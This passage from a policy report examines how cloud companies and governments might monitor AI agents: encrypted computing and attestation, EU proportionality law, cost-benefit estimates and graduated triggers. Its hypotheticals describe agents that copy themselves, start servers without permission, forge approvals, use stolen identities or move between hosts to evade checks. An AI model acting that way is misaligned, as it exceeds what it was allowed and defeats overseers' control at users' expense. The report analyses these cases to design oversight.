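The overseer has to trust the chipmaker's manufacturing, firmware and protection of its keys. Researchers have extracted the secret used to derive the signing key from the first chips to support AMD's system. An attacker with that secret could forge reports from those chips. Customers' information may also leak indirectly, because the cloud company can still observe the timing of some operations. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays a report of a cheap attack that defeated the protections of all three main chipmakers.

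That attack requires physical access to the machine. An agent renting a server remotely wouldn't have that access, but the cloud company would, and so would a firm that owned its servers. Physical attacks are therefore a greater threat to a customer's secrets than to checks on a remote agent.

Protection for data moving between graphics processors is newer. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 doesn't encrypt its main memory or its direct links to other processors, though the next generation encrypts both. On the newer machines, customers can't yet verify the software that manages those links, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026).

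Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, found that it slowed inference by about 1 to 3 per cent and training by 10 to 13 per cent, although a poor set-up could reduce performance by 30 to 40 per cent. With a 2 per cent slowdown, a deployment costing $14,400 a month would lose computing time worth $288 a month.

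A copied agent could afford that too, and would gain the same protection as the insurer. *Governing Through the Cloud* noted that a cloud company would need to see a customer's code or data to shut down a particular dangerous model, such as one that spread like a computer worm. Encryption makes that harder because the company's monitoring software can't look inside the encrypted machine, and the processor disables detailed performance measurements so that they don't leak secrets.

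Even with encryption, the cloud company still has the bill and the volume of network traffic. Asad and Grunseid found no increase in energy use, so a power probe might still distinguish training from inference, although encryption delays could change the power pattern.

Supporters of encryption reply that customers can prove chosen facts about their jobs while keeping the rest secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes this possibility. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for language models. A protected machine hashes the inputs, runs the requested operation, hashes the outputs, and includes all the hashes in a signed report. An overseer can then confirm, for instance, that a certain model produced an answer by comparing the model's hash with one from a trusted authority. The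 system added less than 11 per cent to the running time of common operations.

With a similar system, the insurer could prove, without revealing its data, that its server had run an approved hail program. But a copied agent wouldn't volunteer a proof, and neither would most honest customers unless a rule required it. Even then, the agent could prove that it was running a popular open model with standard software, and the overseer still wouldn't know whose instructions the model was following.

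A more useful proof would show that the user had given permission. The cloud company could require a program that checks for the user's signed approval before it starts work, and attestation could confirm that the server had loaded that program. This would stop the insurer's agent from starting thirty-nine extra servers without approval, unless it had stolen the user's signing key.

### Cost and readiness

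Ansari rates 20 ways of overseeing AI models in use and considers usage records ready now. Attesting AI services in protected hardware is perhaps two to three years from wide use, and zero-knowledge proofs of a model's full calculation are five to ten years away. The table gives a judgement on each method, using these ratings where they apply.

| Method | What stays hidden | What it could detect | Cost | Readiness |
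|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage totals | Programs, files and messages | Large or sudden rentals, groups of new accounts | Very low, since the records exist | In use |
| Workload classification | Programs, files and messages | Training, or a job that differs from the declared one | Low with built-in readings, higher with a probe on each processor | Research tests |
| Private set intersection | Customers whom only one company flagged | An agent using the same identifier at two companies | Seconds of computing for thousands of accounts | In use for other purposes, such as checking for leaked passwords |
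| Aggregate analysis | Individual conversations, from staff | Similar behaviour across many accounts | An AI summary of each conversation | In use at Anthropic |
| Zero-knowledge message audit | The text of messages | False counts of messages | Under 4.14% in a small test | Prototype |
| Attestation of encrypted jobs | Everything the customer doesn't choose to prove | An unapproved program, if the cloud requires proof | About 1–3% for inference, up to 11% with detailed proofs | Hardware on sale, few AI services offer it |

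Ansari's ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rated none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a company that wanted to evade oversight and had a state's resources.

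## How much monitoring is proportionate to the risk?

Every kind of monitoring intrudes on somebody, even if it hides most of a customer's work. European courts use the principle of proportionality to decide whether a law may intrude on privacy. The test has four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim:** the law must pursue a goal important enough to limit a right.
2. **Suitability:** the law must help to achieve that goal.
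3. **Necessity:** no less intrusive measure would achieve it as well.
4. **Balance:** the benefit must outweigh the intrusion.

A law that fails any step of the test is invalid. The test would apply to a law that required cloud companies to monitor agents. It would not apply directly to a company that chose to monitor them, although data protection law has similar requirements.

### How Europe's top court has treated mass records

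The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, has mostly applied the test to phone and internet records. Like payment records, these show who dealt with whom and when. A 2006 directive made phone and internet companies keep such metadata on all their customers for six months to two years, to help investigate serious crime. The court declared the directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

The directive passed the first two steps. Fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, and the records could help investigators. Opponents pointed out that criminals could switch to anonymous services. The court agreed that this made the directive less useful, but still found it suitable.

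The court found that the directive went further than necessary. It covered almost everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime and people bound by professional secrecy. It didn't require a court or independent body to approve access, and it didn't ensure that companies would irreversibly destroy the data when the retention period ended. The court also held that making companies keep the records was an intrusion even if officials never looked at them.

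Governments complained that they had lost an important tool. In 2020 the court upheld the ban on keeping everyone's records as a precaution but set out several exceptions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) summarises. Governments may:

- order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited time, and analyse them automatically, if a serious threat to national security is "genuine and present or foreseeable" and a court or independent body can review the order
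- require companies to keep records on particular groups or places, chosen by objective criteria
- require companies to keep customers' identities, with no time limit
- make companies preserve existing records for longer once there is reasonable suspicion of a serious crime
- collect records in real time on people whom they have a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism, normally after independent review

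The court relaxed its position again in 2024. Its *Combating criminal offences and interference with fundamental rights* (2024) lets governments make internet companies keep everyone's network addresses to fight any crime, if the records don't allow "precise conclusions" about people's private lives. Companies must keep the addresses strictly separate from other data. La Quadrature du Net, the campaign group that brought the case, wrote in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) that the court had "considerably watered down" its earlier rulings.

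In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposed extending this approach to all phone and internet metadata. Companies would have to store each category of data separately for as long as they held it. His opinion isn't binding, and the court has yet to rule (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026). In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet* (2026), Berthélémy and Lund, who both work for digital rights groups, urge the court to reject his proposal.

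Keeping records separate would have protected the man with Parkinson's, whose records were revealing mainly in combination. But it would also prevent investigators from linking an agent's purchases across several companies, which is how they might discover that the agent had split a large rental between them.

EU law used to let people search registers of company owners if they could show a legitimate interest. A new law against money laundering then opened the registers to everyone. In *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the law's aim and agreed that public access could help achieve it, but found that the extra benefits over the old rules didn't make up for the extra intrusion on privacy. The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the court held that this didn't justify public access. A public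 register linking agents' wallets to their owners would face the same objection.

### Three proposals under the test

The table applies the test to three possible laws. The results are predictions, because these rulings did not concern agents' payments and banks already have a legal duty to keep many records.

| Step | Log every agent's payments for two years | Verify customers who rent servers above a set amount | Inspect an account's content after an alert |
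|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Yes, if the law targets serious harm | Yes | Yes |
| Suitability | Probably, though few known cases would have shown up | Yes for tracing a firm, less so for an agent with a stolen identity | Yes, if the company can read the content |
| Necessity | Probably not | Probably, if the threshold is high enough | Only if asking the user and checking metadata haven't settled the matter |
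| Balance | Poor, because nearly all the records concern honest users | Better, because fewer people are affected | Depends on how reliable the alert is |

The purpose of monitoring matters because the court allows greater intrusions for more serious threats. Preventing attacks on hospitals might justify keeping records that would be too intrusive if the aim were only to prevent a $160 overcharge.

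Logging every payment has much the same weakness as the 2006 directive. It would cover every agent's user without any reason to suspect them, even though spending caps would prevent many of the losses while revealing less about users. A government could try to rely on the exception for national security, but it would have to show that agents posed a genuine threat that was at least foreseeable. So far, the evidence of agents copying themselves comes from tests.

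Verifying identity is easier to defend because the court treats a customer's name as less revealing than a record of what the customer does. A law requiring a cloud company to verify every buyer of a two-cent weather reading would still be hard to justify.

Inspecting content intrudes most on each person it affects, but it could be limited to very few people. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the court found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact, partly because it didn't let officials learn what people had said. Scanning every user's requests to an agent could violate the essence of that right, in which case no benefit could justify it. An alert may be weak grounds for inspecting even one account, because most alerts about rare events are likely to be false.

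### Putting numbers on the balance

In economic terms, monitoring is worthwhile if

p × r × H > P + T + F

Here p is the probability of the harm in a given year, r is the share of that risk that monitoring removes, and H is the size of the harm. The downsides of monitoring are the loss of privacy (P), the cost to trade (T) and the cost of false alarms (F). If the harm happens many times a year, p is the expected number of incidents per year.

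Consider a scheme that logs the payments of ten million agents. The figures are invented, except that the false alarms follow the earlier example:

- Users would each pay $2 a year to avoid the logging, so the privacy cost is $20 million.
- Compliance costs $1 per agent, or $10 million.
- The scheme raises 10,000 false alarms a month. Each costs $20 to review and $50 in disruption to the user, or $8.4 million a year in total.

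The scheme therefore costs $38.4 million a year.

An agent that rents servers without permission does modest harm. If there are 120 such incidents a year and each does $60,000 of damage, logging that prevents half of them saves $3.6 million a year. Even preventing all of them would save only $7.2 million, so the logging isn't worthwhile.

A cheaper measure could be proportionate, such as having the cloud company ask users to confirm unusual rentals. If it sent 10,000 unnecessary messages a month, and each took a minute to answer, they would use about $80,000 of users' time a year at $40 an hour. If asking for confirmation prevented a third of the incidents, it would save $2.4 million.

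If an agent could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself widely and doing $1 trillion of damage, the proportionate amount of monitoring depends on two numbers that nobody knows.

| Chance of catastrophe in a year | Share of the risk that monitoring removes | Expected benefit | Worth $38.4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $10 million | No |
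| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | $10 million | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $50 million | Yes |

The cost is uncertain too, because no study has measured what people would pay to keep their agents' purchases private. If users valued their privacy at $20 a year instead of $2, the scheme would cost $218.4 million and fail in all four cases. No study has measured how much payment monitoring would reduce the risk of a catastrophe either, and the probability of that catastrophe is a matter of judgement.

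Comparing the scheme with doing nothing also makes it look better than it is. Suppose checking only large or unusual rentals costs $2 million a year and removes 8 per cent of the risk, while logging everything removes 10 per cent. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the full log adds $20 million of benefit but costs an extra $36.4 million. The court reasoned similarly about company registers when it compared the new rules with the old ones.

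Adding up costs can also hide who bears them. In the formula, ten million people who each lose privacy worth $2 count the same as 200 people who each suffer $100,000 of harm because someone exposed their illness. Under the legal test, a court can object to the harm to those 200 people even if the total looks acceptable.

### Is a small chance of catastrophe reason enough?

People who want to act early point out that monitoring takes years to build. The American rule on identifying foreign cloud customers is still not in force, almost six years after it was first ordered. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles annually, and monitoring cuts that chance by 10 per cent, the $38.4 million scheme becomes worthwhile in two years. If work starts only then and takes three years, the scheme will be ready when the annual chance is about 1 in 300. A copied agent might also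 be impossible to recall, so a government that waited for the first clear case could act too late.

Opponents reply that the same reasoning could justify almost any surveillance. If human extinction counts as a loss of $1 quadrillion, roughly eight years of the world's economic output, a one-in-a-million chance of it would justify the scheme. Nobody can tell from present evidence whether the risk is one in a million or one in a billion. Doubling the assumed harm would also justify twice as much intrusion, even if nothing about the agents had changed.

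Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger promises to return tomorrow with a fortune if the victim hands over his wallet today. The victim doubts him, but the mugger keeps raising the sum until even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet.

Monitoring could also cause a catastrophe if a government used a record of everyone's purchases to crush its opponents and stay in power indefinitely. In the extinction example, monitoring lowers the chance of disaster by one in ten million. If it raised the chance of an equally bad dictatorship by the same amount, there would be no net benefit.

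Supporters of early action can answer that an unmeasured risk isn't necessarily tiny. In tests, agents became much better at copying models within a year. Supporters can also agree to require evidence that a monitoring method could detect a copied agent, however great the possible harm. Few of the payment records in the known cases would meet that requirement.

Opponents also doubt that a government would give up monitoring introduced for an emergency. Berthélémy and Lund note that France and Denmark now keep records for national security more or less permanently, although the court arguably meant this to be exceptional. The EU has allowed online services to scan for child sexual abuse material under a temporary exemption from privacy rules. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, but the EU restored it in July and extended it to April 2028, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim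 measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026).

The scanning exemption can also be read more favourably, as a power that has lasted because people still think it is needed. It covers voluntary scanning, the problem it addresses has grown, and lawmakers had to vote again to restore it. The need for agent monitoring could be hard to judge, because if no catastrophe happened, supporters could credit the monitoring while opponents could conclude that there had been no danger.

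The case for acting early is stronger for preparation than for data collection. Governments could agree on credentials, test detectors on simulated agents and require cloud providers to be able to preserve a suspect account's records, all without logging anyone's purchases. Monitoring could then start sooner if evidence pointed to greater risk. This would only partly address opponents' concerns, because an existing system is easier to turn on and to use for other purposes.

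### Matching the monitoring to the evidence

Under graduated monitoring, most users would face few checks, and scrutiny would increase only when something crossed a threshold. Otsuka and colleagues suggest monitoring overall patterns and requiring strong identity checks only for high-risk decisions. They doubt that checking every interaction is sustainable. If every agent dealt with every other, 100 agents would form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 would form 499,500.

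Designers could use several triggers:

| Trigger | Example | Honest users it would catch | Dangerous agents it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum spent | $10,000 in a month | An insurer renting forty machines for two nights | A copy on one processor at $3,600 a month |
| Computing power | 100 processors at once | AI start-ups and weather forecasters | Copies spread across many hosts |
| Autonomy | A week without the user's approval | Someone whose agent watches for cheap flights | An agent that forges approvals |
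| Ability to copy | A model that passed a replication test | Most users of a popular model | An untested or modified model |

A cloud company can already measure spending and computing power. It usually can't tell how independently an agent is working, so monitoring triggered by autonomy would need information from the model company. The ability to self-copy is a property of the model rather than the customer, so it is a better reason to test a model before release than to investigate the people who use it.

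After an alert, a cloud company could proceed in stages. In the crop-insurance example, it might:

1. notice from the billing records it already keeps that the firm's agent has started forty machines
2. ask the firm to confirm the rental through a contact that the agent doesn't control
3. if the firm denies it, pause the other thirty-nine machines and keep that account's logs beyond their usual deletion date
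4. ask an independent reviewer for permission to inspect particular files, if there is further evidence of serious harm
5. tell the firm what it inspected and how to challenge the decision

The third stage resembles the court's exception for preserving existing records. No one needs to keep every customer's logs for years in case one of them matters.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that constant requests for approval can lead to fatigue and superficial consent, so too many questions would make the second stage less useful. At the fourth stage, the reviewer should rely on records that the agent didn't write, and the firm should be able to see those records if it appeals.

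Deletion dates protect users only if lawmakers respect them. In 2022 the EU's data protection supervisor ordered the police agency Europol to sort or delete large amounts of personal data. A few months later, lawmakers changed the rules so that Europol could keep using some of it. The supervisor challenged the change, but the EU's top court dismissed the case in November 2026 because the supervisor had no right to bring it. The court didn't decide whether the change was lawful, as Alexandersson (2026) acknowledges in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, a critical account from a Swedish campaign site. A later change like this wouldn't affect data that a company had already destroyed.

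Monitoring can also continue after the law authorising it expires. Section 702, the American power to collect foreigners' communications from US companies, lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued because a court had approved the programme for another year in March. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that no court has tested whether this is lawful, and that the continued collection probably made lawmakers less eager to settle the matter. The expiry clause did give leverage to critics who want officials to obtain a warrant before searching the data for Americans' communications. That dispute was still holding up renewal in November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). An expiry clause for agent monitoring would need to end collection on a fixed date and specify what happens to the data.

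### Small copies and large customers

Thresholds based on size work poorly when a dangerous agent is small. The November 2026 threshold for renting out advanced chips is about 760 H100 processors, while one copy of a model with a trillion weights needs the equivalent of about nine. If regulators used the same threshold for agents, one customer could run 84 copies without crossing it.

Lowering the threshold to nine H100s would catch a single copy of that size, but it would also flag a great many honest customers and still miss smaller copies. The crop-insurance firm, for example, models hail on forty machines with eight H100s each, which together have about 35 times the copy's computing power.

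Duration might be a better trigger for checks than size, because a copied agent has to keep paying for its server. A cloud company could check the identity of any customer who ran a server continuously for a month, however small. If these checks cleared 95 per cent of the 20,000 round-the-clock customers in the earlier example, the company would have 1,000 left to examine. But a copied agent could pass the check with a convincing stolen identity, or avoid it by moving to another host every three weeks.

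Agents that people run on their own machines may have no provider to apply a threshold. For these agents, *Right to History* (2026) proposes keeping a record on the user's machine that would show whether it had later been altered. An honest user could keep the record private until it was needed to help answer a false accusation. But an agent that had copied itself to someone else's computer would have no reason to keep such a record.

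Large, lawful firms create a different problem because they cross almost any threshold every day. A cloud company might give them a standing exemption to avoid thousands of pointless alerts. If an agent then took over nine of the thousand processors in such a firm's account, it would add less than 1 per cent to the firm's usual use, and probably only the firm's own staff could notice.
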